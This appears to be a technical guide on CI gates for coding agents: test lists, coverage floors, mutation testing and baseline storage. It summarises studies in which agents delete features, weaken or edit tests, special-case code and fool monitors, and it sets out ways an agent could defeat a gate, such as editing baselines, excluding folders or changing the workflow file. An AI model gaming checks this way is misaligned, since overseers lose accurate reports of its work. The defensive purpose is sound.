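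The models are older than BOBA's, and a single round can involve much larger changes. A bad round could also become the starting point of the next one, so a test that broke in round 5 and recovered in round 6 still counts. But one of the agents could see the failing tests throughout, which suggests giving agents the test results isn't enough to prevent regressions.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used shorter sequences, with 100 episodes of three maintenance tasks each, and tested five coding systems with two models. In the best combination, 24% of episodes stayed fully resolved, which means the agent solved all three tasks and the tests of earlier tasks still passed. In 48 of the other 76 episodes, the agent failed the first task, before there was any earlier task to break, so the 76% failure rate overstates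 how often agents caused regressions.

None of these studies used a gate that rejected bad changes, so their figures show how often a never-regress list would block agents, not how much damage would get past one. BOBA gives some idea of what happens after a rejection. Given one chance to repair each failed request, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of them when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. A gate should therefore print the names of the broken tests. It should also rerun the whole list after every repair, because the repair rounds raised the share of sequences with a regression by three to nine percentage points.

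Asking another agent to review the change is a poor substitute. When Cuadron and Gupta had the ten models judge finished work, seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones.

### Passing tests, warning counts and later trouble

Pan and colleagues also examined which problems in agent-written code make the next task harder. They ran every later task twice with the same agent, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests from earlier tasks, because the agent had either broken them or never made them pass. Agents starting from such code solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. All the accumulated tests passed at the end in only 1.9% of these cases.

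The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code had passed the earlier tests. After Pan and colleagues excluded the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, agents passed all tests 2.7 percentage points more often when they started from their own code than from the developers', a difference that could be due to chance. BOBA similarly found that agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' once it had passed the hidden tests, with results ranging from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The next request failed far more often when the code had an undetected failure, and this was mostly not because those requests were harder.

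Pan and colleagues then looked for structural warning signs in the code that passed its earlier tests. They measured six properties of the agent's changes, such as extra lines, complexity and the number of other parts of the program affected. None predicted when the agent would fail a task it had solved when starting from the developers' code.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 36 such failures occurred. The estimate for complexity is so imprecise that a more complex change might cut the odds of later failure to a tenth or raise them fivefold. Three tasks also give messy code little time to cause trouble, and the study didn't count linter warnings.

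A team that has time to set up only one ratchet should start with a never-regress list, because failing tests have been shown to make an agent's next task harder, and nobody has shown the same for warnings. A ceiling on warnings is still worth having to enforce a security rule, to phase out an old method, or to keep the code readable for people.

A ceiling on ordinary style warnings may not address what agents do badly. Chen and colleagues compared agents' successful solutions with the developers' code using Pylint, a Python linter, and a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. Fifteen of the 20 models beat the developers on the Pylint score, but all 20 did worse on the index. Code can clearly have few warnings and still be complicated, though it is disputed whether a low index predicts real trouble.

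A list of passing tests can only protect behavior that some test checks, though. In one of Pan and colleagues' episodes, the agent had to make a scheduling library work in Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function. The developers had defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the calls that its task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code later added from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the file. The name didn't exist in the agent's version, so eight of the ten tests for the third task failed. A never-regress list couldn't have caught this when the agent made the first change, because no test yet depended on the missing name.

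## How does a coverage floor work, and what does it leave unmeasured?

A coverage floor sets the minimum share of a project's code that tests must run. But a test can run a line without checking the result, and coverage still counts that line.

### Line coverage, branch coverage and two kinds of floor

Line coverage is the share of executable lines (those that do something, unlike comments) that run during the tests:

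line coverage = executable lines run by the tests / all executable lines

Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions instead:

branch coverage = outcomes that occurred / all possible outcomes

Suppose a function lowers the price if the customer is a member. A single test with a member runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the condition is never false in that test, so branch coverage is only 50%.

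A floor can apply to the whole codebase or only to the lines that a pull request adds or edits. Codecov's *Status Checks*, the documentation of a service that posts coverage results on pull requests, gives the example of a function called `divide`. A developer adds two lines to it, one that checks the divisor and one that raises an error. Coverage is 72% for the whole project but 0% for the changed lines, because no test runs them. A test that divides 10 by 1 runs the check and brings coverage of the changed lines to 50%. A second test, which divides by zero, triggers the error and brings it to 100%.

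A floor on the whole codebase leaves slack if nobody tightens it. With C covered lines out of T and a floor of f, a change can add up to

C / f − T

untested lines. If tests cover 8,500 of 10,000 lines and the floor is 80%, that is 8,500 / 0.8 − 10,000 = 625 lines. Raising the floor to 85% removes the slack, but a developer or agent can still add 100 untested lines by testing 85 old ones, because 8,585 of 10,100 lines is also 85%. This is the swap problem from the section on ceilings again. Hilton, Bell and Marinov (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution*, examined 7,816 builds of 47 projects and found that the set of covered lines can vary widely while the percentage stays about the same.

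A floor on changed lines prevents that trade but doesn't check the rest of the code, so it wouldn't catch an agent deleting the only test of an old function. Vitest, a JavaScript test runner, offers a third option. According to its *coverage* page, a negative threshold sets the maximum number of untested lines, so −1,500 would cap the example codebase at its present 1,500. The table compares the three rules on that codebase.

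| Change | Whole codebase ≥ 85% | Changed lines ≥ 85% | At most 1,500 untested lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 lines, 85 of them tested | passes | passes | fails |
| Add 100 untested lines, test 85 old ones | passes | fails | fails |
| Add 100 untested lines, test 100 old ones | passes | fails | passes |
| Stop testing 50 old lines | fails | passes | fails |

The best pair of checks is a coverage floor for changed lines and a cap on the number of untested lines. The cap is stricter on new code than a percentage floor, and it doesn't fail when someone deletes tested code, even though the deletion can lower the percentage.

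All three rules depend on which files the tool counts. By default, Vitest counts only files that the tests import, so an agent can add a 400-line file that no test touches without changing the result. If someone later writes a test that runs 100 of those lines, the total falls from 85% to 8,600 / 10,400 = 82.7%, and the floor blocks the new test even though more code is now tested. Listing the source folders in Vitest's `include` setting avoids this.

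### Noise and tolerance

Coverage can differ between two runs of the same code. Code that retries after a timeout, for example, runs only when something times out. If the baseline rises automatically whenever a run exceeds it, it ends up at the highest coverage any run has happened to reach.

Suppose the code's coverage isn't really changing and each run varies at random. After n runs, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the highest yet, so it falls below the floor with probability

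n / (n + 1)

if ties are rare. After nine harmless changes, the tenth fails 90% of the time. Rerunning the check until it passes can make this worse, because the run that passes may set a new record.

The usual remedy for fluctuating coverage is a tolerance t, so that a change passes if m ≥ b − t, where m is the measured coverage and b is the baseline. *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems* (Bailey and Cadar, 2025) found that only two of nine C and C++ projects explicitly tracked coverage in CI, and both had trouble with fluctuations. Developers of the text editor Vim set their CI to accept drops of less than 0.05%. Developers of the data transfer tool Curl stopped using their coverage service in 2018 after large swings, though they still check that coverage doesn't shrink drastically.

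A tolerance has to be at least as large as the difference in coverage between the luckiest run and an ordinary bad one, so it also lets some untested code through. With the floor at 85%, a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points allows five untested lines in the example codebase and 588 in a codebase of a million lines. Jest-Ratchet, an add-on that raises the coverage thresholds of the test runner Jest, has a sample configuration with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, which would allow 240 untested lines in the example codebase.

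Any allowed drop in coverage should be measured from a stored baseline. By default, Codecov compares each pull request with its own base, and a team can choose how large a drop to allow. If the team allows 0.05 points, a hundred pull requests in a row can all pass while coverage falls by a total of five points. With a stored high-water mark, the total loss can't exceed 0.05 points.

Some tools offer rounding as an alternative. Jest-Ratchet raises the threshold for every gain of 0.01% unless a team sets a tolerance or has it round down to a whole number. Rounding leaves an arbitrary amount of room, because coverage of 95.85% gives a floor 0.85 points lower, while 95.02% gives one only 0.02 points lower. A similar tool, jest-it-up, can be set to raise the threshold only after a minimum increase. That makes updates rarer, but the run that triggers one may still have unusually high coverage by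 chance.

### Bernstein's two levels

Bernstein combines both kinds of floor. The first requires tests to run 85% of the lines that a pull request changes, up from 80%. The second compares total coverage with a high-water mark of 77.51%, allowing 0.05 points for noise. When the total rises, a script opens a pull request to raise the stored mark. The script can't write to the main branch directly because the branch requires checks, so the old mark stays in force until someone merges the update.

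A separate weekly job proposes raising the changed-line floor by one point, up to a cap of 90%. This proposal is also a pull request, which a maintainer can close to decline the increase. According to the documentation, the weekly schedule is off by default until someone has tried the job by hand.

Unlike an ordinary ratchet, this one has a target, and it would reach the cap in five weekly steps. Total coverage would rise much more slowly. If every change only added lines and just met the 85% floor, the codebase would have to grow by half for total coverage to go from 77.51% to 80%. Reaching 80% sooner would require writing tests for old code.

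Both levels are advisory, however. If a pull request misses the changed-line floor, the job prints a warning but still passes. The total check runs only after a merge, so it can't block one. Advisory checks are sensible while a team learns how often they fail wrongly, but they give an agent that looks only at pass or fail no reason to add tests.

Bernstein's own CI causes some false alarms. Merges come so quickly that a new run often cancels the previous one, which may already have uploaded a partial report that makes coverage look lower than it is. The documentation advises against lowering the baseline in response, and against making the total check stricter until complete reports are reliable.

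### When the coverage report is missing

If the coverage report is missing or unreadable, Bernstein's script prints a warning and skips the comparison. It does this because changes to documentation don't trigger the coverage run, so they produce no report, and failing them would be pointless. Codecov has a setting for the same situation, and by default the check passes.

In a blocking gate, this choice would let some changes through without measuring their coverage. A change that crashes the coverage tool, or saves the report under another name, would get the same result as one that only corrects a spelling mistake. This can also happen by accident. By default, Vitest writes no coverage report when a test fails, so one failing test could also disable the coverage check.

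It is safer to decide from the list of changed files whether a report is necessary. If a pull request changes only documentation, the gate can skip the check. Otherwise, a missing report should fail the check. The list of exempt files should be short, because Hilton and colleagues found that changes to non-code files often affect coverage.

### How well tests cover agents' changes

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of those that changed code other than tests, 50.4% included no test changes. For 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, they also ran the projects' test suites and measured coverage of the changed lines:

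changed-line coverage = covered lines / (covered lines + missed lines)

Existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 1,079 of the Python pull requests, they covered none of the changed lines. The agents' own tests raised coverage in 136 Python pull requests, so at least 943 of the 1,664 (57%) went in without any test running a changed line. Any coverage floor above zero for changed lines would have blocked them.

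Even when agents changed tests, coverage of their code rose in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python ones. The Java figure is better than it sounds because existing tests already ran every changed line in 27 of the 64 cases, and coverage rose in 23 of the other 37. In Python, about three-quarters of the pull requests without a gain did add tests, but those tests ran other code. Dipongkor and colleagues do not settle why. Some tests may not have run properly in the environments the researchers rebuilt, which would make the Python figures too low. The pull requests also come from a dataset first described in 2025, so newer agents may do better.

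Error handling had the least coverage. Tests missed 81% of the lines that agents added in Python's error-handling blocks and 86% in Java's, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. A percentage floor does little to prevent this, because a 100-line change can meet an 85% floor with all 15 lines of its error handling untested.

### Running a line is not checking it

Tests can run every line of a function without detecting that it does the wrong thing, which is the limit of all these measures. Codecov's `divide` example shows this, presumably by accident. The function's last line returns `x * y`, but both tests pass because one uses 10 and 1, which give 10 whether multiplied or divided, and the other only checks the error.

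Large tests can leave the same gap in real projects. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes a file that had 100% statement coverage and 75% branch coverage but no unit tests (small tests of individual functions). The coverage came from one big test of the whole application, which happened to call the file's functions but didn't check much of what they returned.

Tests that use mocks can also run code without fully checking it. A mock stands in for something the code depends on, such as a payment service, and returns answers chosen by the test's author. A test with a mock can run every line of a checkout function and pass, even if the real service now expects a different currency format. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but those tests are reliable only to the extent that the mock behaves like the real service.

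Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analyzed 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Much of this gap may come from the kinds of projects that use agents. When agent and other commits were compared within the same repositories, the typical figures were 27% and 24% in those with 10 to 49 agent commits, a difference Hora and Robbes call negligible. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the figures were 36% and 28%, still a small effect. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by names such as `mock` and `fake`, and didn't test whether the mocks hid bugs. Their findings are a reason to look at mocks in review, but weak evidence that agents overuse them.

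### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the code. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and runs the tests on each. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass.

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants tested

In Codecov's example, the mutant made by replacing `*` with `/` survives, which would show a developer that no test distinguishes multiplication from division. Böckeler's file had 13 surviving mutants despite full statement coverage.

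Mutation scores are usually lower than line coverage, whether an agent or a person writes the tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests had 90.5% line coverage and a 75.2% mutation score, while human-written tests had 73.0% line coverage and a 56.6% mutation score. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) also found Claude's tests broadly comparable to human ones by four methods, two of them based on mutation. The gap between running code and checking its behavior is therefore a weakness of coverage as a measure and isn't specific to agents.

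Agents' tests catch fewer injected faults in the agents' unnecessary edits than in their necessary ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed in 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' tests killed 73.2% of the mutants in necessary edits. In unnecessary edits, the agents' tests and the benchmark's own tests each killed only 31.2%.

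The main drawback of mutation testing is its running time, because each mutant needs its own test run. With 1,000 mutants and a two-minute test suite, a full check takes about 33 hours on one machine. Böckeler found it too resource-intensive to run continuously and started incremental runs by hand. Testing only changed code takes much less time. The over-editing study tested about seven mutants per task, and seven runs would take about two minutes if each took 16 to 17 seconds, as a typical check did in BOBA. For a project whose tests take 20 minutes, seven runs would still take over two hours.

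A floor on the mutation score of each change would be erratic, since one surviving mutant out of seven moves the score by 14 points. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them. A flaky test that fails by chance counts as a kill, so a floor that tightens automatically will drift upward here too. It is more useful to show the agent the surviving mutants in each change and ask for tests that kill them, and to apply any floor only to the whole codebase.

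Code with a perfect score can still be wrong. Böckeler calls tests that expect faulty behavior a much harder problem than weak tests. Suppose `divide(10, 2)` wrongly returns 20, and an agent adds a test that expects 20 in order to kill the surviving mutant. The test passes, kills the mutant and joins the never-regress list, so the next agent to correct the function fails the gate.

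## How can an agent satisfy a ratchet without improving the code?

To correct `divide`, the next agent has to edit the test that expects the wrong answer. An agent that breaks `divide` can pass the gate with the same kind of edit. Editing a test is only one way to make a failing check pass without improving the code.

### What the agent can change

An agent can change the baseline, the measurement settings, the suppressions and tests that determine the result, or the product itself. The table shows which ratchets each change defeats if nothing else stops the agent. An assertion is the line of a test that compares the actual result with the expected one.

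| What changes | Example | Ceiling on warnings | Coverage floor | Never-regress list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | a higher ceiling, a lower floor, a test taken off the list | defeated | defeated | defeated |
| Measurement settings | a rule switched off, a folder excluded, an altered script | defeated | defeated | defeated only if the script reports failed tests as passed |
| Thing measured: suppressions | a comment that exempts a line | defeated | defeated | holds |
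| Thing measured: tests | a removed assertion, a new test that checks nothing | holds | defeated by tests that check nothing | defeated by weaker versions of listed tests |
| Product: deletion | removing the feature that contains the violation | defeated | defeated if the feature had few tests | holds if a listed test uses the feature |
| Product: special cases | code that gives the right answer only in the test | holds | holds | defeated |

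The gate catches excluded and skipped tests on the never-regress list only if it requires every test on the list to have the status "passed". Deleting a feature can raise coverage. If tests cover 8,500 of a codebase's 10,000 lines and an agent deletes a feature made up of 500 untested lines, coverage rises from 85% to 89.5% (8,500 / 9,500).

The methods lower in the table are harder to detect. Baselines and settings are in a few known files, so a gate can check those files for edits. It can also count suppressions, as the Android script does, and run the old version of a test on the new code to see whether the agent has weakened the test. Changes to the product are the hardest to judge because making them is the agent's job.

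Researchers have measured how often agents delete features and alter tests, but apparently not how often they edit baselines or settings. The closest evidence is Böckeler's experiment, in which the agent often raised a limit it was allowed to raise.

### Deleting the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, prepared 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature, and planted defects in 25 of them. Most of the defects broke a project rule that isn't evident from the code, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that every new command have a test. The coding agent Claude Code then worked on each pull request five times for each combination of three models and three conditions, giving 125 runs on defective pull requests per combination.

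In the first condition, the agent worked alone. Its instructions were to review the change against the project's conventions, fix any problems the pull request introduced, and keep its edits small. In the other two conditions, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. In one of these conditions, CodeAssure also reported when the agent removed a file that the pull request had added. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure.

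The table gives the number of runs in which the agent got rid of the defect by removing the feature, usually by deleting a new file. The percentage is the share of runs with a repair that compiled and kept the feature.

| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 removed, 26% repaired | 19 removed, 54% repaired | 7 removed, 69% repaired |
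| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 removed, 46% repaired | 29 removed, 70% repaired | 2 removed, 90% repaired |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 removed, 45% repaired | 17 removed, 85% repaired | 0 removed, 93% repaired |

Working alone, the largest model removed the feature most often, in 44 of 125 runs. A check that tested only whether the defect was gone would have counted 80% of its runs as successes, although the model made a working repair in only 45%.

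Giving the agents the findings did not reliably stop them from deleting the feature. Sonnet deleted it almost as often with the findings as without them, and Haiku deleted it more often with them. The deletion check had a larger effect. Turning it off raised deletions from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. Haiku and Sonnet also made significantly fewer working repairs without the check, while Fable's drop from 93% to 85% could be due to chance.

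Deleting a new file that contains a defect technically fixes a problem that the pull request introduced. But Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that had no defect. An agent therefore doesn't need a failing check to do this, and the instruction to look for problems was apparently enough to prompt the deletions.

A ratchet that compares base and head can't catch this kind of deletion, because the new file doesn't exist in the base. Deleting it brings the code closer to the base, which normally passes every ceiling, floor and list. To detect the loss, a gate has to compare the head with an earlier version of the same pull request, or with a list of what the task should add.

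CodeAssure's deletion check has gaps too, because it looks for missing files. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but deleted the new behavior inside it, such as a validator (code that rejects invalid input). The check also reported deletions without blocking them. Nine runs still ended with the feature removed. In six of them, CodeAssure had reported the deletion but the agent didn't restore the feature, so a blocking gate would have stopped those six.

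These figures need independent replication, since a high number of removals helps sell a deletion check. Wynter wrote the test for each planted defect before any run, used a scorer separate from the checker and published the outcome of every run. But after reviewing scored outcomes, Wynter added rules for emptied files and undone renames and rescored all the runs, which moved nine from repaired to removed. The agents' edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The agents also had no compiler and couldn't run tests, which made deleting code easier and less risky than rewriting it, so they might delete less if they could compile and test their changes.

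### Changing the tests

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a study from the same month, found very little tampering with tests. It tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) on up to 20 small repositories each, with three requests per repository. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 requests, which was expected because the tasks called for new tests.

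A narrower screen looked for removed assertions, added markers that tell the test runner to skip a test, and code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the original ones. It flagged 45 steps, which removed 101 lines of assertions in total, and found no cases of the other two.

A removed assertion doesn't necessarily mean a weakened test, because a diff usually shows an edited line as one line removed and another added. The result for the original tests is better evidence that the agents weren't hiding failures, but it apparently covers only the tests that came with each repository. It wouldn't reveal damage to tests that an agent wrote in an earlier step.

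Dhuri's agents had little reason to tamper. The tasks were feasible, and without a rules file the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests at the final step. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the two agents whose commands Dhuri could read, ran the test suite before finishing every step. Wynter's agents had to find violations of rules they often couldn't see, and they couldn't run the result. The two studies also measured different things. Dhuri's screen would not have caught a removed feature unless a test changed with it, and Wynter did not count weakened tests.

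*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly low rate of test hacking. Models received the human-written tests for 800 SWE-bench tasks and wrote code to pass them. Three engineers inspected the runs and found seven cases of test hacking, or 0.9%. The models that proposed the changes could read files but couldn't edit them directly or use a command line, which left them fewer ways to cheat.

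Agents cheat far more often when no honest solution exists. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmark tasks to contradict the task descriptions. One version changed a single expected value, for example from 4 to 5. The other kept the original assertion and added a second one that contradicted it. The instructions forbade changes to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the specification. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when a value was changed and 54% when the assertions contradicted each other.

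On the contradictory tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also often changed the product so that it behaved differently in the test than elsewhere.

Making the tests read-only keeps agents from passing by editing them, but agents can still pass by writing special cases into the product. Zhong and colleagues restored the tests before scoring, so edits to them had no effect on the score. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. Hiding the tests entirely brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

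The conditions under which the agent worked also mattered:

- On simpler, single-file tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, they only cut it from 66% to 54%.
- Letting agents resubmit after a failed test, as a gate does, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.
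- Letting the agent end the task by calling for a person cut the rate on the contradictory tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

The last result is the most useful for a team with a ratchet. An agent that can't pass the gate should be able to report this and stop, and the team should accept that as a way to finish a task.

These models are old now, but newer ones still cheat on the same benchmark. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 29% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for Opus 4.1 in the earlier study. The two studies allowed runs of different lengths, so this is only weak evidence of improvement.

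Whether evaluators count such passes as successes can greatly change a model's score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating attempts marked as failures, more than 270 hours with them marked as successes, and 71 hours with them discarded. METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating could similarly mislead a team that compares agents by how often they pass its gate.

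### Honest edits with the same effect

A legitimate repair can teach an agent a harmful habit. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, an agent first worked through ten sessions in which the code was correct and read-only and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. In its notes for later sessions, the agent often wrote a general rule to update the test whenever it didn't match the code. With such notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%. The notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

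The researchers also reversed the situation in 50 cases, making the test correct and breaking a safeguard in the read-only code. In one case, a function should have returned a retention period of 3,650 days for an unlisted type of record, but returned 0. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. Agents that had their notes from the earlier repairs instead weakened tests like this one until they passed. Changing 3,650 to 0 in a test looks just like updating an old version number, which was one of the legitimate repairs.

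Agents in a real project will make many legitimate repairs of this kind, because later work regularly makes old tests obsolete, as it did in BOBA's sequences.

An agent can also write wrong code and matching tests because it has misunderstood the task. In part of Dhuri's study, the repositories contained a rules file. One rule required a key on any request a caller might repeat, such as a payment, so that repeating it would have no further effect. Codex CLI also required a key for operations where the task had not asked for one, and its own tests passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that it had finished and its tests passed, but most of the hidden tests failed. Dhuri considers the agent's reading of the rule defensible. If its tests were added to a never-regress list, they would protect the mistake, as in the `divide` example.

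Sometimes the agent relies too much on the check. One of Wynter's pull requests left four calls to a function broken, and CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had fixed all four in every run without CodeAssure.

A gate should treat these cases the same way as deliberate cheating, by blocking the change and requiring approval. If the test for the retention period now expects 0, records can be deleted early whatever the agent was trying to do. Intent matters when a team decides whether to keep using a model or rewrite its instructions, but the team can work out the intent after the gate has blocked the change.

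A test of the required behavior can expose both kinds of failure. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the task. Some agents had overlooked a case, such as assigning a list to itself in reverse order. In a clearer case of gaming, a test compared only the sizes of two compressed snapshots, and the agent cut the end off one to make it smaller, which left it unreadable. To confirm that their new tests were correct, Yao and colleagues used each benchmark's reference solution, which an ordinary project doesn't have.

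Judging an agent's intent would be unreliable. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in records of SWE-bench runs, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it. In one run, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the agent let an outdated name take priority because the altered test expected it. The agent called this backward compatibility, and the monitoring model accepted the explanation. It isn't clear whether the agent was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

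A gate that applies regardless of intent will block some good changes, so its trigger should be narrow. Edits to test files are far too common to serve as the trigger. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories, found that the odds of a change to test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part, among pull requests of equal size in the same repository.

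In Dhuri's study, a gate that blocked every edited test file would have stopped 88% of the steps, and one that blocked every removed assertion would have stopped 9%. A gate that blocked only code that passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones would have stopped none. In a project that changes old behavior on purpose, this last gate would stop some correct changes, and a person would have to approve them. It also needs a copy of the original tests that the agent can't edit.

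## Where must the baseline be kept so that the agent cannot rewrite it?

A gate depends on its baseline, measurement settings and script, so all three must come from somewhere the agent can't write to, and so must the tests on a never-regress list. Either the agent has no permission to change these files, or its changes take effect only after someone else approves them.

The command that runs the linter needs protection as well as the baseline. By default, ESLint keeps its baseline in a file in the project's root folder, and ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* tells users to commit that file with the code. But a command-line argument can set a different location, so an agent that can edit the command can leave the protected file alone and point the linter at a copy with higher counts.

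### One change, five arrangements

Suppose a folder contains 15 forbidden calls and its ceiling is 15. An agent adds a sixteenth call and, in the same pull request, raises the stored ceiling to 16. Whether the gate blocks the pull request depends on where it reads the ceiling.

| Source of the number | Result | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline file in the head | passes | almost none | any edit to the file |
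| The same file, guarded by a local hook | blocked only if the hook works | setup on every machine | removing or avoiding the hook |
| Baseline file in the base | fails | fetching one more file | loosening the file in an earlier change |
| A new measurement of the base | fails | a second run for every change | violations merged without the gate |
| An outside service | fails | a service to run or pay for | false measurements sent to the service |

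Many tools read the baseline from the head because they use the file in the folder they are checking. The gate then finds 16 calls and a ceiling of 16, so it passes. This check still stops an agent that adds a call by accident and doesn't change the ceiling. A raised ceiling also appears in the diff, though a reviewer can easily miss one changed digit in a long pull request.

A local hook can run before each commit, as Notion's does, or the agent's software can run one before each edit. The hook can block a change to the baseline and alert the agent immediately. But it usually runs with the agent's permissions, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to delete the hook or change the baseline file in a way the hook doesn't check. The gate then reads the edited baseline of 16 and passes the change.

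If the gate reads the baseline file from the pull request's base, it compares 16 calls with a ceiling of 15 even if the pull request changes the file. This takes one extra Git command and is the best choice for most teams.

Measuring the base commit again gives the same result without a stored number that the agent could edit. The second run hardly matters for a five-second linter, but it does for a 20-minute test suite. A team can save the result for each base commit and reuse it, but the saved result is then a stored baseline and needs the same protection.

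An outside service keeps the baseline in its own database, and the agent has no password or key for it. But if the service is down, nobody can merge, and someone who checks out last year's release doesn't get last year's baseline with it.

GitHub has a built-in rule, still in public preview, that works partly like this. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a repository can block a pull request if coverage drops by more than a set number of percentage points. Administrators control the limit, so an agent with ordinary write access can't change it. But the rule compares each pull request with the default branch (the repository's main version), so small permitted drops can add up, as they can with Codecov. The rule can also require a minimum coverage percentage, but someone has to raise it by hand.

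### Excluding a directory

All five arrangements can fail if the agent changes the measurement settings. Suppose six of the 15 calls are in a subfolder called `import`. Without touching the baseline, the agent adds its new call there and puts the subfolder on the list of excluded paths.

| Calls counted | With the base's settings | With the head's settings |
|---|---|---|
| In the base | 15 | 9 |
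| In the head | 16 | 9 |

A gate that uses the head's settings counts nine calls and passes the change, regardless of where the baseline of 15 came from. Measuring the base again doesn't help if the gate still uses the head's settings for the head. It then compares nine calls in the head with 15 in the base, or with nine if it uses the head's settings for both. The gate catches the new call only if it measures both versions with the base's settings. A local hook helps only if it also protects the settings file.

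Excluding the subfolder can also lower an automatic ceiling too far, to 9. When someone includes the subfolder again, the gate fails because the count is seven calls over the ceiling.

An agent can get the same effect by editing the gate's script to skip the subfolder or to exit without an error regardless of the count.

Settings are often spread over several files. An ESLint configuration is a JavaScript program that can load other files, and the project's package list determines which version of the linter CI installs. The gate should take all of these from the base. If a pull request adds a rule or a source folder, its new settings then take effect only after the merge. The gate can also run the check with the new settings and print the result without enforcing it.

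### Loosening now, using the room later

An agent that can merge its own changes can get past a baseline stored in the base branch by using two pull requests. The first raises the ceiling from 15 to 20 and leaves the code alone. It passes because the gate reads the old ceiling of 15 from the base branch and counts 15 calls. After the merge, the ceiling in the base branch is 20, so the agent can add five calls in the second pull request. The agent can exclude a directory in the same way, because the new settings apply to later pull requests once they are merged.

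The gate therefore has to check the baseline file as well as the code. With m for the count in the head, a ceiling passes only if

m ≤ b(base) and b(head) ≤ b(base)

where b(base) and b(head) are the numbers stored in the two versions. The second condition lets an agent lower the number but not raise it. Settings and scripts have no such simple test, because a script can't generally tell whether an edit to another script makes it stricter. A person has to approve those edits.

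Measuring the base again keeps no record of earlier counts, like a script that stores only the latest one. If the count is 15 and an administrator overrides the gate to merge four new calls, the next comparison accepts all 19, while a stored ceiling would still be 15.

Parallel branches have the same effect when each passes separately but the merged code exceeds the ceiling, because a gate that remeasures the base accepts the extra calls from then on. GitHub's strict setting, the default for required checks, prevents this by requiring each branch to include the latest base before it merges. This takes more CI runs, because every merge makes the other open branches out of date.

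A team that can afford both runs can combine the methods and require

m ≤ min(b(base), count in the base)

The stored number remembers the past, and the new count removes any slack that nobody has recorded yet.

### Which version of the gate runs

Taking the script from the base is easy to get wrong on GitHub, because some events run the pull request's own version of the gate. GitHub Actions, the platform's CI system, runs workflows defined in files that are also stored in the repository. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the ordinary `pull_request` event uses the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial merge of the head into the base. A pull request can therefore change its own gate by editing the workflow file.

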